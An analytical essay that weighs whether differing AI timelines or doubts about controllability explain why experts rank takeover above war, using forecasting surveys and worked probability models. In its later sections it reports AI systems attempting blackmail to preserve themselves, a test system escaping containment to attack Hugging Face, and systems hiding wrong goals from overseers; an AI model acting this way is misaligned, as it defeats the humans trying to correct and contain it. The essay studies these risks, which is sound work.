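The objection is a good one, because some sceptics did expect people and AI to merge slowly, in a way that fitted none of the answers. If they left such futures out and the concerned group counted them, part of the 405-year gap between the groups comes from the wording. But the wording probably doesn't explain all of it, because the groups also differed by 43% to 2% on economic growth, which was defined much more clearly.

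The same reader shared most of the concerned group's views but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. This matters a great deal for takeover, because a world in which AI ruled over billions of living people would not meet the study's definition of existential catastrophe. One concerned participant lowered their forecast during the project after deciding that some of what they feared was takeover rather than catastrophe in this sense. The concerned group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% may therefore understate how likely each group thought a takeover was, by an unknown amount.

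A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post argued that one of the detailed criteria for the best crux was much harder to meet than the rest. Frontier models run on specialised hardware, and the commenter thought that meeting this criterion would take a team of human engineers. If so, evaluators could find plenty to worry about and the question would still resolve as no, which would reassure the concerned group.

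### Whether news about progress changed anyone's mind

Nobody in the concerned group raised their risk estimate during the study, although it ran just after the release of GPT-4, when AI suddenly looked closer to many people. If the pace of progress drove their fear, their estimates should have risen. Instead, six of the 11 lowered theirs, and three of those six said it was because governments and the public had started to take the danger seriously. One of them went from 60% to 30%. For these three, the same news that made advanced AI seem nearer also made a sensible response seem likelier, and the second effect outweighed the first.

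Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one raised theirs only to correct a typing error. Everyone also spent weeks arguing with the other side, so their changes may not reflect AI progress alone. Still, the forecasters lived through rapid progress and, on the whole, became no more frightened.

Forecasters can also all underestimate the pace of AI progress yet disagree about risk. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both forecasts were too late and only five years apart, yet the experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'.

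By their own account, the sceptics should perhaps not have become much more worried since then. In 2023 their median estimate of the risk was 0.12% whether or not AI met the study's test for coding by 2030. It was also 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematical problems, and 0.1% if it didn't. They already expected clever software. They said they would worry if an AI seized resources, swung an election on its own initiative or killed people in growing numbers.

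## Whether advanced AI can be controlled: the rival explanation

The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study worried more about AI acting against people's wishes than about clever software. That fits a rival to the timelines explanation, namely that experts rank war and takeover differently because they disagree about whether anyone can control advanced AI.

Two people with the same timeline can rank war and takeover in opposite orders. Suppose both expect superintelligence by 2030. One thinks its makers will keep control of it, so she worries most about which government it will serve and whether a rival will attack before it is finished. The other thinks the makers will lose control, so he worries most that the system itself will take over.

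### Three doctrines about the future of AI

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a 2026 conference paper by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts experts' public statements into three schools of thought.

People who hold the dominance doctrine think that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Once AI systems do most AI research, a country's rate of progress depends on how good its best systems already are, so even a small lead keeps growing. The leader can then have its systems design and produce new weapons, perhaps including missile defences or cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating. Some of them expect superintelligence as early as 2026 to 2029. They also expect its operators to be able to control it.

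Those who hold the extinction doctrine largely agree about how fast AI will progress and how powerful it will become. But they think developers are not on track to learn how to control superintelligence before they build it, and that humanity will then die out or permanently lose its power.

The replacement doctrine is a looser collection of views. Its adherents think AI will take over much of the work people do but leave states and economies recognisable. Most expect slower progress, and many think AGI will require scientific breakthroughs that are unlikely soon. They worry about unemployment, concentrated wealth, faked evidence, and harmful decisions that nobody is accountable for.

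Amadori and colleagues say that Leopold Aschenbrenner, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Yann LeCun each fit fairly neatly into one category. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States and its allies to reach superintelligence before China does. Yudkowsky, one of the first people to study the danger from AI, puts the chance of extinction above 95%. LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who is sceptical of current methods, puts it at zero. On this classification, Aschenbrenner and Yudkowsky roughly agree about how fast AI will advance but disagree about whether it can be controlled, as the rival explanation predicts.

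Other published estimates also vary widely among people who expect rapid progress. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives 10% to 25% for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and 50% for Paul Christiano. Amodei's figure includes deliberate misuse, and the estimates come from different years and different questions. The paper also notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk have mentioned figures in about the same range as Amodei's, and that all three are still building AI.

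### Four combinations of pace and control

If pace and control are separate questions, their answers can combine in four ways. Amadori and colleagues don't rank war against takeover, so the rankings in this table are inferred from what each doctrine implies.

| | People can control superintelligence | People can't control superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence is near** | War first, because rivals may fight to avoid domination (dominance doctrine) | Takeover first (extinction doctrine) |
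| **Superintelligence is distant** | War ahead of takeover, but perhaps behind unemployment and other social harms (most of the replacement doctrine) | War first for the next few decades, takeover first over a longer period (no matching doctrine) |

Expecting superintelligence sooner makes people who are confident it can be controlled more afraid of war, but barely changes their fear of takeover. Takeover becomes the greatest fear only for people who already doubt that control is possible, so news of faster progress should change the ranking only for them.

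The popular explanation usually rests on comparing a security analyst from the bottom left of the table with an alignment researcher from the top right. They disagree about both pace and control, so this comparison can't show which disagreement explains their different rankings. Comparing people who agree about one and disagree about the other would be more informative.

In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours (*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*), Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, gave the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research. He ranks loss of control first among five problems with superintelligence, concentration of power second and a third world war third. Unemployment and misuse by terrorists or criminals come last.

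Kokotajlo accepts most of the dominance doctrine's case for fearing war. He imagines Vladimir Putin watching American companies take Russian jobs and wondering whether AI will soon be able to counter his nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo fears both war and takeover because he expects AI to advance quickly, but he ranks takeover higher because he doubts that AI can be controlled and thinks that, under current conditions, AI systems are more likely than not to turn on us.

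The "war first" entry for the dominance doctrine is right only if war and takeover are the only choices. Some people in that school may be more afraid that a rival state will rule the world without a fight. Amadori and colleagues also describe "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence uses it to overthrow their own government. Neither outcome is a war, and neither is an AI takeover, since people would still be giving the orders.

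Disagreement between governments about these doctrines could itself lead to war. A government that accepted the dominance doctrine might take extreme measures to stop a neighbour's AI programme. If the neighbour saw AI as an ordinary technology, it would regard them as unprovoked aggression and might retaliate.

### How far to trust the classification

The authors are not neutral about control. Alex Amadori and Andrea Miotti work at ControlAI, which campaigns for a global ban on developing superintelligence. ControlAI states in its *About Us* that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than people, and that it has drafted bills for Britain and the United States. Eva Behrens and Gabriel Alfour work at Conjecture, whose chief executive, Connor Leahy, has praised a coalition calling for a ban, as ControlAI (2025) reported.

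Their interest in the subject is a reason to be careful with some of the paper's broader claims, though it doesn't make the three categories wrong. For example, Amadori and colleagues write that, among experts who expect superintelligence soon, virtually all agree that people could not control it without first solving the alignment problem. A selection of public statements can't establish that, because people with strong opinions are more likely to make them.

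People also say different things to different audiences. The paper cites Amodei's writing on export controls under the dominance doctrine, gives his risk estimate under the extinction doctrine, and uses one of his essays to illustrate the replacement doctrine. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge between doctrines. If researchers had asked Amodei in a survey how likely he thought each outcome was, his three positions might have turned out to be consistent.

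Amodei and Altman also don't fit neatly into the table. Both predict dramatic progress within a few years, yet according to the paper, their essays describe a world whose economic and political order survives. So a person can expect superintelligence soon, expect people to control it, and still not especially fear war. Fear of war also depends on whether they think a lead in AI would allow one country to overpower the rest, and Fearon and Mazarr both have doubts about that.

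Surveys avoid some of these problems. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, finds that they cluster around two views of AI, as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the table gives the average for each profession.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
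|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always just turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AI will be a tool without its own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Safety researchers and academics differ by 1.64 points on whether people could switch off an advanced AI and by 1.32 points on how far away AGI is. They differ by only 0.36 points on whether AI will develop a drive to preserve itself. The two groups therefore seem to disagree more about whether people could stop advanced AI than about what goals it will have.

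The sample included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, so the difference between 1.64 and 1.32 could easily be chance. The sample also had no separate group of security analysts. The more reliable finding is that people who thought AGI was too far away to worry about tended to hold other sceptical beliefs, so the two explanations are hard to separate even in survey data.

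In this survey, respondents who were more familiar with AI safety research tended to be more worried and to have more doubts about whether AI can always be shut down. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI that is more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Reading the research may have caused those doubts, or people who already had them may have been more likely to read it.

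### Why control might hold

The best reason for optimism is that developers have advantages over an AI system that no one has over a human rival. They can retrain it, test it as often as they like and decide what it can access. Kokotajlo's own plan for safe development relies on these advantages. Under the plan, independently trained AI systems monitor each other while teams of people repeatedly try to break the defences.

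Developers could also use AI to solve the problem. Kokotajlo doubts that a decade would be enough if only humans did the research. But he thinks a billion honest AIs, as able as human researchers and thinking a hundred times as fast, could plausibly work out in a few years how to align something smarter than themselves.

Some optimists don't think a superintelligence would be hostile. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want faster AI development, dismiss the idea that superintelligent AI will inevitably destroy humanity. They are right that it isn't inevitable, but most people who rank takeover first would still do so if the chance were 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor make the more substantial argument that people can keep control by withholding power from capable systems.

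### Why control might fail

The main reason for pessimism is that the worst failures may be invisible until it is too late to correct them. In Rodriguez and Cox (2026), a shorter version of the same interview, Kokotajlo says that a system clever enough to realise it had the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer needed to. Engineers normally make technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it, which they can't do when the failure is hidden.

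If an honest system and a deceptive one would both behave well in a test, good behaviour in that test is no evidence either way. An optimist can therefore fairly object that the theory of hidden failure is hard to disprove. Research into the internal workings of AI systems would help, because it might distinguish two systems that behave identically.

Kokotajlo also worries that people will stop understanding the AI systems they are supposed to control. He describes a system whose design another AI invented the week before. Its supervisors could follow its research only through its own summaries, and they would also rely on it for strategic advice.

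The optimists' plan to use AIs as researchers faces this problem too, because it works only if those AIs are honest. Kokotajlo proposes stopping at roughly human level, where people can still check the work, and making sure the systems are honest before going further. No one knows whether that would succeed, but it means that control of superintelligence depends heavily on how long developers are willing and able to stop.

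### How each side reads the evidence of 2025 and 2026

Some of the most worrying evidence comes from tests reported in 2025 by researchers at Anthropic, an AI developer, and Palisade Research, an independent group. In these tests, AI systems acted to preserve themselves. According to Amadori and colleagues, this included trying to blackmail developers, though the systems were not capable enough to succeed outside the tests.

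Pessimists see this as confirmation that AI can acquire drives nobody intended. Optimists can point out that developers found the behaviour in a test, published the result and can now work on the problem. Both readings are reasonable. The tests are evidence that training can produce unwanted behaviour, but they don't show how often developers would miss it in a more capable system.

In a more serious case in July 2026, AI that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped a supposedly closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a separate company. Nobody had told it to do this, and it did so apparently to get a better result on the test.

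Later that month, Kokotajlo said that AI systems had already disobeyed instructions, cheated on tests and, when told to, hacked computers. But he said this was the first time one system had done all of this together, in the real world and against another company. He also thinks the system's apparent goal was short-term because its training tasks lasted a day or less. He expects future systems to pursue goals such as annual profits or victory in a war, and to fail in correspondingly bigger ways.

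An optimist would emphasise that Hugging Face noticed the attack and told OpenAI, which could then make a repeat less likely. Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, raised a version of this argument when she asked Kokotajlo why developers couldn't keep fixing such problems as they arose. He replied that this works only for failures people can see. The incident supports Kokotajlo in that containment failed, and the optimists in that the system's behaviour was conspicuous and people outside the company caught it.

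Kokotajlo described a new paper in which researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to help someone choose between a better-paid job and one they were more passionate about. Claude was somewhat more likely to recommend the better-paid job when the employer was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. Kokotajlo used this to illustrate how companies could gain power by building unnoticed biases into their models. If Anthropic didn't intend the bias, it is also a small failure of control. Either way, outsiders detected it with a simple experiment.

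These examples provide little evidence about whether people could control a superintelligence. The Hugging Face attack also affects beliefs about how fast AI is advancing, because it showed both how capable the system was and how badly its makers had contained it. Someone who became more worried about takeover after reading about the attack might have shortened their timelines, lost confidence in control, or both.

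### How pace affects control

Amadori and colleagues say that proponents of both the dominance and extinction doctrines think a misaligned superintelligence would be able to escape human control. The two groups disagree about whether developers will solve the alignment problem in time, which depends partly on how fast AI advances.

A simple model separates the two parts of that question. Suppose every year of research has the same chance of producing a reliable method of control. Let m be the number of years that would give an even chance of success, and T the number of years before superintelligence arrives. Then:

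P(control in time) = 1 − 2^(−T/m)

If two people both think the problem needs about ten years (m = 10), but one expects superintelligence in two years and the other in thirty, they will put the chance of control at about 13% and 88% respectively. Their apparent disagreement about control comes entirely from their different timelines.

If two people both expect superintelligence in two years, but one thinks m is 1 and the other thinks it is 50, they will put the chance of control at 75% and about 3% respectively. That gap is almost as wide, even though they agree on timelines.

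In this model, the pace of AI progress matters most to people with intermediate views on control. People who think AI is only a tool believe that humans already have control, and people who think control is impossible in principle expect to lose it whenever superintelligence arrives. Neither group has much reason to change its mind about control when timelines change.

Many people who rank takeover first seem to hold intermediate views. Kokotajlo thinks researchers could probably solve alignment with enough time, but he expects they won't have it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence but thinks they can slow it down until the world is ready. Even with such a deal, Kokotajlo sees about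 a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

Alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) makes a similar comparison in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, which describes five futures with different amounts of political support for safety. He put the risk of takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and at 75% with almost no dedicated effort. The futures in between include one with a plan led by the US government, with one to three years for safety work, and one in which a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months. Greenblatt has since said he expects cooperation to reduce the risk by significantly less than these figures suggest.

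Neither set of estimates shows how far the risk would fall if progress slowed only because the technology was difficult. In Greenblatt's futures with more time, governments and companies also try harder. Kokotajlo's plan would slow companies down, but it would also make them publish their research methods, which should help outsiders find problems.

The pace that matters here is also closer to takeoff speed than to arrival date. Kokotajlo wants most of the delay to come after AI has matched top human experts, when it could help with alignment research. A three-month takeoff would give researchers little time to work with such systems, even if it came after a thirty-year wait. By the same reasoning, AGI in 2028 followed by ten years of careful development might be safer than AGI in 2050 followed by a race.

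Delay can even make a later takeoff faster. The world keeps building data centres, so if countries agreed to slow down and the deal then collapsed, they would resume the race with ten or perhaps a hundred times as much computing power. Kokotajlo's plan therefore includes ways to destroy the data centres built after the deal if the deal breaks down. An expert who expected such a collapse could think advanced AI will arrive late and still expect people to lose control of it.

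### Evidence that would separate pace from control

The most direct test would be to ask security analysts and alignment researchers how likely people are to keep control of AI under several timelines. Each timeline would need to specify when AI matches the best human researchers and how long it then takes to reach superintelligence. That gap could be six months, five years or thirty years, with the same level of safety effort in each case.

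If both groups gave similar answers for each gap, timelines would explain their disagreement about control. If the analysts were much more confident of control than the other group even for a six-month gap, timelines could not explain the disagreement. The groups' answers might also move closer together as the assumed takeoff got slower, which would mean both explanations were partly right.

Researchers could also run the reverse test, asking an alignment researcher to assume that superintelligence arrives in 2030 and reliably does what its operators intend. If the researcher then ranked war above takeover, doubts about control must have caused the original ranking. Rosenberg and colleagues came close to this test when they asked about a theoretical solution to the alignment problem. Such a solution would have removed most of the worried group's fear, but Rosenberg's team didn't ask whether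 the group would then rank war first.

Records of how individuals change their minds would also help. Amadori and colleagues report that Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, raised his estimate of the risk from 20% in 2021 to 80% in 2023. If he also shortened his timelines in those years, that might account for much of the increase, but if they hardly changed, he probably became more pessimistic about control. Kokotajlo's timelines have moved in both directions since April 2025, so his risk estimates from the same months would be especially useful.

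Experiments could test whether extra time makes AI systems easier to control. A developer could train two systems to the same level of ability, give one six more months of safety work, and have outsiders look for dangerous behaviour that the developer's own tests missed. If the extra work made little difference, or only taught the system to behave well when it detected a test, slower progress would be less reassuring than Kokotajlo and Greenblatt hope.

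## A worked calculation of how much timelines change the ranking

No survey has yet separated experts' views on how fast AI will advance from their views on whether it can be controlled. In the meantime, a calculation can show how much a change in timelines could alter a person's ranking of war and takeover, and whose rankings it could alter. Several of the inputs are guesses, so how the result varies with them matters more than any single result.

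### The point at which war overtakes takeover

Let *h* be the yearly chance of a catastrophic AI-triggered war, *T* the number of years until AI could take over, and *q* the chance that a takeover follows if no such war happens first. An expert's beliefs about timelines determine *T*, and their beliefs about whether people can control AI largely determine *q*.

If *h* stays constant, the chance of getting through *T* years without such a war is e^(−hT), where e is about 2.718. At 0.1% a year for 50 years, for example, it is about 95%. So:

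P(war before AI could take over) = 1 − e^(−hT)

P(takeover) = q × e^(−hT)

War is the likelier of the two when

T > ln(1 + q) / h

where ln is the natural logarithm. When *q* is small, the right-hand side is close to q / h, which is simply the number of years the risk of war needs to add up to the risk of takeover. With *h* at 0.1% a year, the thresholds are as follows.

| Chance of takeover once AI is capable of it (*q*) | War ranks first if that is further away than |
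|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 year |
| 1% | 10 years |
| 5% | 49 years |
| 20% | 182 years |
| 100% | 693 years |

Ruth, the hypothetical deterrence expert, expects superintelligence in 2150, 124 years from 2026. Imran, the hypothetical alignment expert, expects it in 2037, 11 years away. If Ruth puts *q* at 5%, she ranks war first on her own timeline and takeover first on Imran's. If she puts it at 0.5%, her threshold is 5 years, which is shorter than both timelines, so she ranks war first on either one. Of these two cases, timelines explain her ranking only in the 5% case. Imran puts *q* at 20% and ranks takeover first on either timeline.

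Changing *T* from 5 to 75 years reverses the ranking only for people whose *q* is between about 0.5% and 7.8%. At every *T* in that span, people with a lower *q* rank war first and people with a higher *q* rank takeover first.

The 0.1% is an assumption, and so are some of the other numbers a calculation like this needs.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of AI-triggered war (*h*) | 0.1% | Assumed |
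| Years until AI could take over (*T*) | 5 to 75 | Assumed |
| Chance of takeover (*q*) | 0.1% to 100% | Assumed |
| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics 0.12%, concerned group 20% | Rosenberg and colleagues |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | Sceptics 90%, concerned group 88% | Rosenberg and colleagues |
| AI dominance by 2100 | Sceptics 2%, concerned group 75% | Assumed, since only median years are published |

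### Published estimates of the risk of war

The assumed *h* can at least be compared with forecasters' many estimates of the risk of nuclear war. In the Open Nuclear Network's survey, the median nuclear expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median was 1% among 41 superforecasters and 10% in a sample of the American public. Spread evenly over about 21 years, the experts' figure is roughly 0.25% a year and the superforecasters' is 0.05%.

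Two other estimates come from outside that study and the surveys it reviews. Professional forecasters working on Metaculus's *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%, which they thought similar to the yearly risk during the Cold War. Stephen Clare, whose figures appear in *Can a war cause human extinction?*, puts the chance of a war this century at least as bad as the Second World War at about 10%.

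| Event | Forecasters | Forecast | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear attack within ten years | 79 security experts, 2005 | 20% | 2.2% |
| Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | 29% | 0.68% |
| Full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 | Metaculus professionals | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| Nuclear weapons kill 10 million by 2045 | Nuclear experts, 2024 | 5% | 0.25% |
| War as bad as the Second World War, or worse, this century | Clare | 10% | 0.14% |
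| Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 | Experts in the 2022 tournament | 8% | 0.11% |
| Nuclear weapons kill 10 million by 2045 | Superforecasters, 2024 | 1% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 | Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 4% | 0.05% |

The highest figures are for events that might kill relatively few people, such as a single bomb. But the superforecasters gave about 0.05% a year both for 10 million deaths and for the deaths of a tenth of humanity, 80 times as many. Perhaps they thought a nuclear war would either stay very small or grow enormous. They may also have paid little attention to the exact threshold, in which case the numbers are accurate only to within a factor of a few.

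A constant *h* is a simplification, but the historical record gives no clear reason to prefer a falling one. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, quoted in the Mershon Center's *What's preventing next world war?*, found "no downward trend in the incidence or deadliness of warfare" over at least 200 years. The decades since 1945 are only limited evidence that the risk has fallen, because if great powers had a 2% chance of going to war each year, they would still have a 21% chance of avoiding war for 77 years.

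All these estimates cover wars with any cause, and nobody appears to have published an estimate of AI's share of the risk. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* warns that rapid progress in AI could increase the danger of war, but doesn't quantify the increase.

The forecasting studies contain a few conflicting clues. Analysts often warn that AI could find hidden nuclear launchers, but when the Open Nuclear Network asked about ballistic missile submarines becoming easier to detect, the median respondent's forecast of catastrophe didn't change. By contrast, Blake, one of the sceptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, expected AI to be so widespread later this century that almost any event that killed 60% of humanity, other than an asteroid strike, would probably involve it.

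Forecasts about Taiwan can be used to estimate part of AI's share of nuclear risk. The median nuclear expert gave a Chinese invasion by 2030 a 25% chance and thought it would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe, from 5% to 10%. For the overall risk to be 5%, the risk without an invasion must be about 3.3%. Suppose AI accounts for 5 of the 25 percentage points, perhaps because it makes an invasion look easier. Without AI, the overall risk would fall to about 4.7%, so AI's effect on the chance of an invasion would account for about 7% of the risk. Even if AI were the reason for every invasion, the share would be only a third.

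The assumed *h* of 0.1% therefore looks rather high. To reach it, AI would have to cause about 40% of the nuclear catastrophes that the experts expect. Even if AI caused all of the nuclear catastrophes that the superforecasters expect, *h* would be only half that. Non-nuclear wars could make up some of the difference, but Clare's 0.14% already includes them. The next table shows whose ranking would reverse if *T* moved between 5 and 75 years, for several values of *h*.

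| *h* per year | Ranking reverses if *q* is between |
|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.1% and 1.5% |
| 0.05% | 0.25% and 3.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% and 7.8% |
| 0.25% | 1.3% and 21% |

Changing *h* changes whose ranking depends on timelines, but the top of the range is always about fifteen times the bottom, because 75 years is fifteen times as long as 5. Differences in timelines can therefore outweigh a fifteenfold disagreement about control, but not a hundredfold one.

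The comparison also favours war by counting 10 million deaths as equal to a takeover. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, argues that nuclear war isn't an existential risk. If he is right and only permanent catastrophes count, *h* for nuclear war is zero, and takeover ranks first for anyone who thinks it possible. Clare estimates about a 1% chance of an extinction-level war this century, which *Can a war cause human extinction?* disputes. Clare's estimate is equivalent to about 0.013% a year from all causes. Even if AI caused every such war, a person with a *q* of 1% would rank war first only if AI couldn't take over for about 76 years.

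### Deadlines, faster races and wars after AI arrives

If the planning horizon ends before AI could take over, war ranks first whatever *q* is. For example, if a defence planner looks ten years ahead and thinks AI won't be able to take over for fifteen years, the chance of war within the ten years is about 1% and the chance of takeover is zero.

However, few people are certain of an arrival date. If the planner's *q* is 20% and there is a 5% chance that AI will be able to take over within the ten years, the chance of takeover by then is also about 1%. Even over a short horizon, a fairly small chance of early arrival can make takeover as likely as war, provided the planner doubts that anyone could control the AI.

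So far, the annual risk of war, *h*, has also been the same whether AI advances quickly or slowly, but a race may well make each year more dangerous. A risk of 1% a year for 5 years gives the same total, 4.9%, as 0.1% a year for 50 years. For someone who expects *h* to rise that much, a shorter timeline would not change the ranking. The table below keeps *h* at 0.1% if AI could take over in 50 years and varies it if AI could take over in 5.

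| *h* on the five-year path | Chance of war in those 5 years | Effect of moving from 50 years to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | Takeover replaces war in first place if *q* is 0.5% to 5.1% |
| 0.3% | 1.5% | Takeover replaces war in first place if *q* is 1.5% to 5.1% |
| 1% | 4.9% | None |
| 2% | 9.5% | War replaces takeover in first place if *q* is 5.1% to 10.5% |

In the last row, shorter timelines make people rank war first, which is the reverse of the popular explanation. This result requires a very dangerous race. According to the Open Nuclear Network, the median participant thought that violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, which would be roughly 0.75% a year on the experts' figures. AI-triggered war alone would have to be likelier than that for shorter timelines to have no effect. A rise to 0.3% is easier to believe, and timelines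 would still have some influence at that level.

War can also happen after AI becomes able to take over but doesn't. The basic formula leaves such wars out, which makes war look unimportant whenever *T* is short. To include them, count both dangers over the same period and let *W* be the chance of war in the years that remain after arrival, given that people are still in control. War then ranks first when

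q < (e^(hT) − 1 + W) / (1 + W)

Suppose the period is 75 years and the risk of war stays at 0.1% a year throughout. If AI could take over in 5 years, war ranks first for anyone whose *q* is below 6.8%. If AI could take over only at the end of the 75 years, that threshold rises to 7.8%. Timelines now affect the ranking only for people whose *q* is between 6.8% and 7.8%. This range is much narrower than 0.5% to 7.8% because, even if AI could take over in 5 years, war could still happen in the remaining 70.

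The ranking then depends on what advanced AI would do to relations between states. If it ended the danger of war, perhaps by making treaties easy to check, *W* would be zero and the original range would apply again. If it raised the risk to 1% a year, because frightened rivals confronted a state with far better weapons, war would rank first on the five-year timeline for anyone whose *q* was below 34%. Someone with a *q* of 20% would then fear war more if AI arrived early and takeover more if it arrived late.

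The model also treats a war as ruling out a later takeover, whereas the concerned group thought a major war would roughly double the risk of an AI catastrophe. Including that effect makes little difference if the chance of war before arrival is only 2%, since it raises the overall chance of an AI catastrophe from about 19% to 19.4%.

### Exchanging the two groups' timelines

The same study allows a different calculation, in which each group keeps its opinions about what AI would do and takes over the other group's timeline. It requires splitting each group's forecast in two:

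P(catastrophe) = P(milestone) × P(catastrophe | milestone)

The equation holds if AI can't cause an existential catastrophe before it reaches the milestone. The first milestone is powerful AI by 2100. The sceptics put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% and the chance of powerful AI at 90%, which implies a 0.13% risk if powerful AI exists. The concerned group's estimates are 20% and 88%, which imply a 23% risk. If the two groups swapped their estimates of the chance of powerful AI, the sceptics' overall risk would fall only from 0.12% to 0.117%, and the concerned group's would rise only from 20% to 20.5%.

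The result is very different for AI dominance. If the sceptics give dominance a 2% chance by 2100 and the concerned group gives it 75%, the chance of catastrophe given dominance is 6% for the sceptics (0.12% divided by 2%) and about 27% for the concerned group (20% divided by 75%).

| | With the sceptics' 2% chance of dominance | With the concerned group's 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics (6% if AI dominates) | 0.12% | 4.5% |
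| Concerned group (27% if AI dominates) | 0.53% | 20% |

If the sceptics adopted the other group's view of dominance, their estimate would rise from 0.12% to 4.5%. That rise of 4.38 percentage points would close 22% of the 19.88-point gap between the groups. On a logarithmic scale, which compares numbers by their ratio, it would close 71% of the gap, because ln(4.5/0.12) is 71% of ln(20/0.12).

Both figures are correct. The sceptics' estimate has become 37.5 times as large and would need to grow only another 4.4 times to reach 20%, so most of the proportional increase has already happened. But most of the increase in percentage points remains, because multiplying a larger number adds more to it.

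The 22% also depends on which group changes its mind. If the concerned group adopts the sceptics' 2% for dominance, its estimate falls from 20% to 0.53%, which closes 98% of the gap in percentage points. The logarithmic figure is 71% either way, because taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, so each factor contributes the same amount whichever group changes its mind. In percentage points, the sceptics would close 22% of the gap by changing only their view of dominance, and 2% by changing only their view of what dominant AI would do. The remaining 76% closes only if they change both.

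The right scale depends on the purpose. Rosenberg and colleagues used logarithms for their measures because they think a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. Logarithms suit the question of why people disagree, but a government deciding how much to spend on prevention would care more about percentage points, since 4.5% and 20% imply very different expected losses.

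### How fragile the exchange is

The 2% and the 75% are the weakest part of the calculation because the study published only the median years for dominance. The concerned group's median of 2045 implies at least a 50% chance by 2100, and 75% is halfway between that minimum and certainty. The sceptics' median of 2450 implies only that the chance by 2100 is below 50%.

We can improve the estimate by assuming that dominance, if it hasn't already begun, has the same chance of beginning each year from 2023 onwards. The median dates then imply a 12% chance by 2100 for the sceptics and 91% for the concerned group. With these values, the exchange raises the sceptics only to 0.93%, closing 4% of the gap in percentage points and 40% on the logarithmic scale. The sceptics probably thought dominance was less likely to begin in the early decades than in later ones, which would make 12% too high, but nothing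 published shows by how much. The next table keeps the concerned group at 75% and varies the sceptics' figure.

| Sceptics' assumed chance of dominance by 2100 | Their risk after the exchange | Gap closed, percentage points | Gap closed, logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 4% | 39% |
| 5% | 1.8% | 8% | 53% |
| 2% | 4.5% | 22% | 71% |
| 1% | 9% | 45% | 84% |

Some catastrophes might also happen without dominant AI. About half of the sceptics' small estimated risk of extinction came from people deliberately using AI to cause it, which wouldn't require AI to become dominant first. If only half of the 0.12% depends on dominance, the exchange raises the sceptics' estimate to 2.3% and closes 58% of the logarithmic gap.

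Dividing one median by another is also only a rough guide, as it was with the tournament's forecasts. Suppose three sceptics put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.12% and 0.2%, and the chance of dominance at 1%, 10% and 2% respectively. The medians are 0.12% and 2%, so the ratio is 6%. But the sceptics' own conditional estimates are 10%, 1.2% and 10%, and the median of those is 10%.

The real sceptics varied far more than that. Their final estimates of the risk ranged from 0.0001%, given by two of them, to 2%. If these three all gave AI dominance a 2% chance, the most worried would have to think catastrophe certain once AI was dominant, and the two least worried would put its chance at 0.005%. So the ratios illustrate the calculation and shouldn't be read as anybody's opinion.

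A single value of *q* also doesn't show how much is unknown. CSET recommends methods that report two numbers, one for how far the evidence supports a claim and one for how far it leaves the claim open. If *h* is 0.1%, someone who reported 0.1% and 20% for takeover would have a threshold anywhere from 1 to 182 years. For almost any timeline in current debates, they couldn't rank the two dangers.

### From the size of the risk to the ranking

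We can use the threshold formula to test whether exchanging timelines would change the two groups' rankings, with existential catastrophe standing in for takeover and *h* again set at 0.1%. With powerful AI as the milestone, *q* is 0.13% for the sceptics, so they would rank war first unless they expected powerful AI within about 1.3 years. For the concerned group *q* is 23%, so they would rank takeover first unless they expected powerful AI to be more than about 205 years away. Adopting anyone else's forecast of powerful AI, including the other group's, would probably not change either ranking.

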